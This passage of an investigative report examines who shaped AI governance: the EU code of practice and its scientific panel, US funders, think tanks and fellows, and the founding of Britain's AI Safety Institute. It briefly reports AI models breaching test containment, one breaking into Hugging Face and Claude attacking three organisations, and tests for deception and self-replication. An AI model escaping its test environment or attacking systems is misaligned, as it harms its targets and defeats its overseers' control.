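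Wavestone cited its clients' privacy, and the other two did not respond. The Commission also did not reply before publication. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the draft code, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, publicly promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

### How discrimination became optional

The treatment of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" is the clearest test of company influence. The second draft listed it as a systemic risk, so providers of the most capable models would have had to test for it and reduce it. Google and Microsoft sent governments papers that used identical wording to ask the drafters to move it to a list of optional risks. The third draft put it on the optional list, and providers had to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced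 capabilities.

The matching requests show that the two companies either co-ordinated or used a common source, such as a trade association's template, but they don't prove that the requests caused the change. The companies had grounds for arguing that the code went beyond the Act, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. But the law was the same when the chairs wrote the second draft, so it alone cannot explain why they changed their minds. Company lobbying probably contributed, perhaps along with pressure from Washington, which would ask the Commission at the end of April to pause the Act's implementation.

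Copyright followed a similar course. The second draft included "copyright due diligence" on data that companies obtained from others. By the third draft, companies only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about that data. In a paper, the employers' federation BusinessEurope had called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

The companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed. The chairs could write a stricter text, but a code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission underestimated its bargaining position, because it could have made the code the official way of judging compliance even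 if nobody signed.

The code appeared on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. The safety chapter names four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, though providers must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

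### Sixty experts without company contracts

The scientific panel of independent experts has the strongest legal position of the three bodies. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set it up, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its rules. The Commission called for applications in June 2025, closed the call that September, and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, two months before it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

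The Commission chooses the members, who serve in a personal capacity for two years and can be reappointed. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The published list has 49 such members, one more than the minimum, and includes at least one from each of the 27 EU countries. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

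Panel members of different nationalities can still belong to the same network. The University of Cambridge reports that five of the panel's 60 members are present or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Those five hold Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish nationality. Four people who chaired or vice-chaired the code's working groups are also on the panel: Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. Their knowledge of the code is useful, but if the AI Office asks the panel whether the code's methods are adequate, some members will be judging their own work.

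Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), members may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one, either when they apply or during their term. By that rule, the 23 company members of the 2018 group could not have joined unless their employers provided no AI. (Companies can instead sit on a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society.)

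Past ties do not disqualify applicants, so Miles Brundage could join although he worked at OpenAI until 2024. Applicants must declare jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years, as well as current investments above a set value and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes the declarations. The rule also does not cover philanthropists. An expert whose institute depends on a donor with strong views about AI must declare the grant but can still serve, and outsiders have to read the declarations to learn about the grant.

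### The alert

The panel's most unusual power is the "qualified alert". Members can send one to the AI Office if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to meet this test if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. A majority of the panel must agree to the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, and the alert must give the reasons and the facts behind it.

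After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and request changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Commission can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the provider. It does not have to do any of these things, but a formal alert would be harder to ignore than a report because Parliament or a court could later ask what the Commission had done about it.

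Members can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission, but they depend on the Commission for evidence and money. To get information from a company, a member leading one of the panel's tasks must make a request supported by at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse it. The AI Office and the Commission's research service jointly provide the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an alert on their own initiative would probably be unpaid.

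The first serious reason to issue an alert came within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, self-improving AI systems and the monitoring of models. The 2018 group had mentioned fears of this kind only in a footnote.

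The incidents also exposed uncertainty about the Act's scope. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market, not those still being tested, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the companies dispute this, a court may have to decide.

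The panel's first visible contribution was a set of questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which the European Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026). The Commission does not say which questions in the requests came from the panel, but the companies had to report each time a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Virkkunen admitted to journalists in Lisbon that the companies reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

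The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November mention no qualified alert. Members first met in person only on 23 November, and spent that afternoon deciding what to study first. They could have sent an alert in confidence, but it would have achieved little because the Commission already knew about the incidents and was questioning both companies. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings might open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

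An alert would matter more if panel members spotted a danger that the AI Office had missed or preferred not to pursue. They would then need evidence from the company concerned, and the AI Office would decide whether to request it.

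## 2018–2026: think tanks, funders and officials in Washington

In Washington, outside organisations can pay people who work inside Congress and federal agencies, whereas the European Commission keeps people with contracts from AI providers off its scientific panel. Private money also reached American AI policy through grants to think tanks and a public commission chaired by a technology executive.

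Some people used more than one of these routes, including Jason Matheny, a former director of the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. He then founded a think tank at Georgetown University, worked in Joe Biden's White House, and became president of RAND, a large policy research organisation. One foundation funded both the Georgetown think tank and RAND while he led them.

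### A commission that followed the budget calendar

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. According to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, its 15 members came from government, universities and industry, and included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. The commission recommended making AI part of regular military operations. Some members had a commercial interest in that advice, because companies like these sell computing services to governments. But their employers were public knowledge, so members of Congress could take that interest into account.

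NSCAI (2020) said it would issue recommendations every quarter, partly because Congress would be working on that year's defence legislation and budget before the commission's final report was due in March 2021. A former spokesperson for the commission told The Batch that lawmakers put 19 of its recommendations into the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy. Congress passed that act before the final report came out, so the 19 must have come from the interim advice. The Batch also credits the commission with more than 190 laws in a single year, which is hard to believe unless the figure refers to individual provisions.

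After the final report, Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik offered 11 amendments to the next year's defence bill to carry out more of the recommendations. According to Vote Smart, a House committee adopted the amendments by voice vote, but they could still be left out of the final law.

One provision that did become law guaranteed the commission a reply, which few expert bodies get. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, reports that the 2022 act required the Department of Defense to respond to each of the commission's recommendations with either a plan for carrying it out or reasons for not doing so. The department also had to report to Congress at least once a year for two years.

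The commission's requests for money were much more ambitious. It wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, according to HFES's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations*. Legislators can copy a reporting duty into a bill at almost no cost, but they would have had to find the money for these increases in each year's budget.

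After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Congress did not appoint the project's members, and no department had to respond to its recommendations.

### One funder and two think tanks

Matheny's think tank at Georgetown, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Matheny was still a member of the national commission when it opened. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

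Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the foundation's reasons for funding the center (CSET). The foundation thought that national security officials worried too much about staying ahead technologically and too little about accidents and arms races, which a contest for superiority could make worse. It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and wanted them to have good advisers by then. It also intended CSET to prepare people for important policy posts.

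The foundation also listed its doubts, including a worry that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that governments would regulate it too early and do harm. This counts against some critics' belief that the foundation created CSET to get AI regulated, although the foundation's views may have changed later.

The foundation chose people whose outlook it already knew, so it probably had little need to tell them what to write. It believed Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Helen Toner, a member of CSET's founding team, had been an analyst at the foundation. She became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025.

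The foundation also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August the foundation recommended another $38.92 million for CSET.

RAND, which Matheny went on to lead, began receiving large gifts from the same source in 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describe the first two, which totaled $16 million. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. The table gives the amounts as the two foundations published them.

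| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launching the centre | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
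| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several programmes, including a China research centre | Good Ventures |
| RAND | No date given | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |

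CSET's three grants add up to about $101.9 million, though other accounts differ slightly. An article on CSET's website puts the August 2021 grant at $42 million, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the total for 2019 to 2021 at $97 million. By all these accounts, CSET depended heavily on a single donor in its early years.

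The listed gifts to RAND come to $41 million, but the list is incomplete, because the foundation also mentions support in July 2024 without repeating the amount. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles American tax filings, counts nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, worth $39.3 million. That is nearly four-fifths of the $50 million in grants that it found for RAND between 2020 and 2024. (RAND also earns money from government contracts, which these filings leave out.)

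The foundation let Matheny decide how RAND would spend each of these gifts. This arrangement gives a donor little control over any particular finding, but it lets the organisation's head start programmes that its other clients have not asked for, which makes his choice of subjects important. In 2023 Matheny chose a training scheme for technology policy and a research fund.

### A professor on loan to the White House

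The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profit organisations, which usually keep paying them. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Matheny used the act while working in Biden's White House to recruit Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity.

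Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, not CSET's donor, paid for his time in the White House. The personal connection is harder to dismiss, because Matheny had founded CSET and later recruited staff from it, and they probably brought its assumptions about AI with them.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken instructions only from Biden and his senior aides. He also pointed out that Donald Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

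The Washington Examiner suggests that the arrangement served Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan helped to design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep them. The case is weak because Open Philanthropy funded CSET two years before Moskovitz's investment, and Anthropic sent its letter after the limits were in force. CSET also had its own reasons to be interested in chips and had published a paper on their importance early on.

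The limits were also somewhat at odds with the foundation's 2019 statement, which warned against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority, because keeping China behind is a way of staying ahead. Either the foundation's grantees had come to disagree with it, or they saw the limits as a way to make a race less dangerous. In both cases, the foundation's wishes alone do not explain the limits.

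In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### Fellows in Senate offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service sends people with technical knowledge to work for officials. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described it in November 2023 as a year-old organisation that trained fellows and helped them find one- or two-year placements. Fellows went to Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder, and Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time.

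Politico investigated the fellowships in October 2023, when the Senate was working out how to regulate AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three colleagues for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped present a plan to license AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees that deal with AI.

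Critics of the programme told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network preoccupied with long-term dangers, and feared that Congress would neglect rules for harms AI was already causing. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it "a conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have an interest. Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs.

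Horizon's answer is incomplete, because even without screening, its fellows could lean one way if most applicants already think AI is unusually dangerous. The critics showed that the fellows had access, but not that they had influence. Senators who already planned to legislate on AI had more reason than others to accept free expert help, so fellows would have clustered in important offices even if they changed nothing there. A better test, like the one Haas proposed for countries, would compare the bills of senators who had fellows with those of senators who did not.

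Lawmakers also had few other sources of advice. Chief executives of AI companies were giving evidence to the Senate that autumn, and critics thought it was hearing too much from them. An office without its own specialist would have had to rely on company lobbyists or whatever its general staff could learn in a few weeks.

### RAND and the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4 covered the most dangerous uses and imposed three main duties (Office of Sen. Reed, 2024). The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidance on testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the Department of Energy had to build tools for similar tests, and developers of the most advanced models had to report to the Department of Commerce.

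Under the order, computing power determined who had to report. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but its developer knows roughly how much computation the training will take. With a computation threshold, a government can therefore ask for information early and spare small companies that could not afford such a large training run. The measure is crude because developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation. The order's definition was an initial one that officials could change.

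In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Its sources said that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was assisting the White House. The fullest public account of this dispute is in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

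RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in drafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when asked. These statements can all be true, because Matheny could have known that his staff were helping the White House without writing anything himself, and an "initial recommendation" can also be a draft if it is submitted as finished text. RAND's drafts would show how much of the wording came from its staff.

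Cruz compared the order with testimony that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's technology and security centre, had given to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks earlier. Cruz found all six of Alstott's policy recommendations in the order. However, the White House was probably well into its work on the long order by the time of the testimony, and RAND was helping with it, so Alstott could have been recommending measures that he knew officials had already chosen. The match supports Politico's report that RAND and the White House worked closely together, but it does not show which of them had the ideas.

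The rest of Cruz's letter is less careful. He described the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, although the reporting duty concerned how companies trained and tested models. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. His strongest point was about Matheny, who led an organisation that helped write the reporting rules and was also one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, a company that would have to follow them.

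Cruz thought such rules protected established companies from competition. This is possible, because large companies can afford more lawyers than new ones. But the threshold exempted small developers at first, so the immediate burden fell on the established companies.

RAND's share of the order was also limited. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) describes commitments outside Section 4, such as working with allies on common principles for regulation.

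### Companies, investors and conservative think tanks

Companies spent more than the foundation and had been spending for longer. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, 5 per cent more than the year before. At that rate, the five companies spend as much in about two years as all the grants in the table combined. Only part of this money concerned AI, because lobbying also covers taxes, competition law and much else. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, companies and wealthy donors have also been able to spend without limit on elections, which gets a politician's attention more effectively than any think tank's report can.

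Companies can also submit comments directly to the government. When it asked for comments on AI policy, it received more than 10,000 responses, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Technology firms often presented AI as a contest between a democratic order led by the United States and an authoritarian one led by China, and many wanted the United States to promote market-oriented technical standards. CSET also studies competition with China, so the two networks sometimes use the same arguments for different purposes.

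Investors gained a more direct route into AI policymaking when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. AIP (2025) reports that Trump told Sacks, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and other officials to write a strategy for "global AI dominance". The White House published its AI Action Plan that July.

The two men also became chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The order that set up the council allows up to 24 members, who should have diverse perspectives and expertise, according to FedScoop. In *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, found one scientist among the first 13 appointees and complained that billionaires and technology and cryptocurrency interests filled the rest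 of the seats. A business leader may, however, know a good deal about technology.

In May 2026 Sacks, who had already left his post as AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, were key to persuading Trump not to sign an executive order on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). No fellow in a Senate office had this kind of access to the president. Kahn adds that much of Trump's political movement favoured regulating AI, so the two men were also competing with the president's own supporters.

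Their success was partly reversed on 2 June, when Trump signed an order that lets the government test the most powerful models if their developers agree. Measuring what the lobbying achieved would require comparing this text with the one he declined to sign in May.

Conservative and free-market groups mostly welcomed the June order because it was voluntary. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, praised it for letting national security agencies test frontier models without slowing innovation (Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance expressed relief that the government would not approve models in advance, as it does with new drugs (*Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes most regulation, was warier. It liked the rejection of licensing but saw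 a growing role for officials in deciding which models are "frontier" and which companies are trusted partners (*Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*).

These groups disagreed about how much government involvement was safe, much as members of the safety-minded network disagreed about chips. They deserve the same questions about their donors that reporters have asked CSET and RAND.

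### What outlasted the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told officials to undo measures that agencies had taken under it, including the reporting duty. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Parts of the order had rested on emergency powers meant for foreign cyberattacks, as the White House told Congress. Neither using those powers nor ending their use required a vote in Congress.

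The chip limits did not fully survive either. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting exports. The provisions that Congress took from Schmidt's commission were law, so a president could not cancel them alone. The commission had advice ready when Congress was writing an annual bill, while RAND had helped with a document that a new president could cancel.

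Some aims of Biden's order returned in weaker form. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 provided for testing, but only with the developers' consent. NIST's institute for testing AI models had kept working with the leading laboratories under a new name. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in, and later that month a letter from Senator Budd's office praised the institute (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). Ruth Whittaker of Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained that presidents had built up and torn down the safeguards several times since 2023, leaving developers unable to plan.

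The network of people outlasted the order. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's senior AI officials had moved to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. In October 2025, CSET added Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce in the Biden administration, to its advisory board.

CSET also kept its access to Republicans. CSET (2026) lists testimony by its staff before House and Senate committees in 2025, and a conference at which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech. The conference was based partly on CSET's study of nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese military contracts. Owen Daniels, one of CSET's directors, told the BBC that parts of Trump's AI Action Plan looked promising in light of CSET's earlier recommendations to the government.

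This is CSET's own account, from a report whose opening letter thanks its supporters. Daniels did not claim that CSET had caused those parts of the plan, and thousands of people had sent in advice, so many of them could find something they had recommended in it. The invitations are better evidence, since a Republican committee chairman had no obligation to speak at a think tank whose founder had worked for Biden. CSET's research on China probably helped, because it was useful to politicians who had no interest in the foundation's worries about accidents.

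Companies remained closer to the president than any think tank was. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Meta signed it, although it had said that it would not sign the European code of practice. The companies had to agree to the terms they would follow, so anyone who wanted stricter terms needed to persuade either them or Trump.

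## 2023: how Britain founded an AI Safety Institute

In September 2023, a small team of AI researchers in the British government announced that it would work with RAND, which was also helping the White House with Biden's executive order at the time. Two months later the team became the AI Safety Institute, which the government called the first state-backed organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Cabinet Office.

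That spring, ministers had initially wanted to help British businesses and public services adopt AI, and had found £100 million to do so. Their emphasis shifted to safety between April and June, before most of the advisers whom critics later blamed for the change had arrived.

### From adoption to safety

In March 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. On 24 April it gave the taskforce its first £100 million. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would fund infrastructure and the purchase of AI for public services, with the first pilot projects due within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to set an example on AI safety, but they presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

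The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that later worked with the taskforce, claims in its newsletter *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the taskforce's purpose had "always been the same: to evaluate, discuss, and mitigate AI risks". This claim does not fit the April plan. Even in September, a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's website described the £100 million as money to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI".

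Before the taskforce had a chairman, Matt Clifford advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary on setting it up. Clifford chaired ARIA, a new state agency for high-risk research, and had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Reuters, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, 2023). Their joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the dangers they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats" (threats to humanity's survival). The April announcement had mentioned no such dangers. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026), which does not give the month.

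By June, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence statement that compared "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. That month, Sunak announced that Britain would hold a global summit on AI. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicking at the time.

On 18 June, eight weeks after the announcement about pilot projects in public services, the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chairman. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now described safety research before the summit as a key focus for the coming months. The companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

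Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He knew the industry as an investor, and as a condition of the job he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make those models safe.

### One researcher, then a team

Hogarth found only one specialist in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join in April and had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), renamed that day from the Foundation Model Taskforce, reported that its researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them. That total is an odd measure of a team, since two or three professors could supply most of it, but the government could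 now examine models that it had previously known only from what companies told it.

Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Others had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, or at small American organisations that study how advanced AI might go wrong.

The taskforce also announced an advisory board of seven. Three were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who would later help draft the European code of practice, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI. Clifford was vice-chairman, and the seventh member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The taskforce said more members would follow. None of the first seven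 came from a trade union, consumer group or civil rights organisation, all types of group that had at least a few seats in the OECD's or the EU's expert group.

The taskforce planned to work with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. It also brought in the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, as well as two people from the Collective Intelligence Project to design tests of AI's effects on society.

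### The advisers' ties

Two days before the summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) described the private connections of several of these people. Its material came from The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group. The article objected particularly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers will do the most good and funds work on long-term risks from AI.

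Christiano had the closest ties to the movement. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, he worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to the foundation and lived with its executive director. The foundation disclosed these ties publicly, and The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) cites its disclosure page. Krueger had helped to obtain a $2.4 million grant from the same foundation for Mila, the Montreal research centre that Bengio directed. Google had given Mila about $10 million in instalments since 2016.

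Clifford's connection was commercial, through Entrepreneur First, which had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, both co-founders of DeepMind. His sabbatical from the firm freed him from its daily business, but he still had reason to care about its investors, one of whom ran a company whose models the taskforce was going to test. The department did not reply when The Citizens asked how it handled conflicts of interest, though the taskforce had said in September that its appointments would follow the normal departmental rules.

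Someone with Clifford's investors might go easy on DeepMind, while someone from effective altruism would be more likely to think it was building something dangerous. *Byline Times* combines the two kinds of tie into one story, in which technology companies encourage talk of doom to distract the public and keep out competitors. A list of grants is not enough evidence for that story. The article also barely mentions the officials from GCHQ and the national security staff, who may well have had more say over what the taskforce tested, since the first risks it named were cyberattacks and biological weapons.

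### Bletchley

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's researchers opened the summit by demonstrating what the models could do. The institute counted 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and the EU, which agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The countries also agreed to support a scientific report led by Bengio (UK government, 2023), for which the institute would provide the secretariat.

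A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller developers. China, which had signed the declaration, is not listed.

The institute opened the same day. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The tests would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators.

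The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave a House of Lords committee two reasons for the state to test AI models itself. She said that companies tested their own models to no common standard, and that some tests needed very sensitive knowledge that only governments had (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The second reason is hard to dispute, because a private laboratory cannot easily check whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon if the people who know the answer work for the Ministry of Defence.

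The institute had no power to make companies co-operate. It was not a regulator, it would not certify any model as safe, and it took no responsibility for decisions to release one. The government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The department kept the rest of the taskforce's original job, which was to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British capabilities.

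All three executives who had met Sunak in May welcomed the institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, as did Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They risked little by praising it, because a critical finding might embarrass a company but could not stop it from selling a model.

### Sentinel

Five days before Hogarth's appointment, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that also advises foreign governments, had proposed a much stronger body. Blair, the former Labour prime minister who founded the institute, wrote the foreword with William Hague, a former Conservative leader, which made the proposal awkward for either main party to dismiss. One of the staff who drafted it recalls in *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague* that they had been planning a paper on AI since publishing a report on science that February.

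*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. The table compares the proposed laboratory with what the government built.

| | Sentinel, as proposed in June | The institute, as founded in November |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing, understanding and controlling advanced AI | Testing and understanding advanced AI, with research on making it safer |
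| Regulation | "Brain" of a British and then an international regulator | Informs regulators but is not one |
| Access to models | Companies promise it, or the law may require it | Companies promise it |
| Hold over companies | Could test powerful models before companies supply them to member governments | None |
| Money | DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as the yardstick | The taskforce's 2024–25 budget, repeated each year |
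| Independence | Legal freedoms like those of ARIA | Grew out of a team inside a government department |
| Leader | A technical expert, perhaps from a leading company | An investor as chairman, with a chief executive to follow |
| Other countries | Join as members | Sign partnerships, beginning with the United States and Singapore |
| Slowing AI down | Could help to co-ordinate a slowdown | No such task |
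| Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI | Loses its AI work to Sentinel | Works with the new institute |

Sentinel would have done much the same research as the institute, but with far more power and money. Blair and Hague thought it better not to fund such a laboratory at all than to fund it too little to matter globally. They listed several conditions as "red lines" and predicted that Sentinel would probably fail if the government did not meet them. The institute did not meet at least the conditions on budget and legal freedom.

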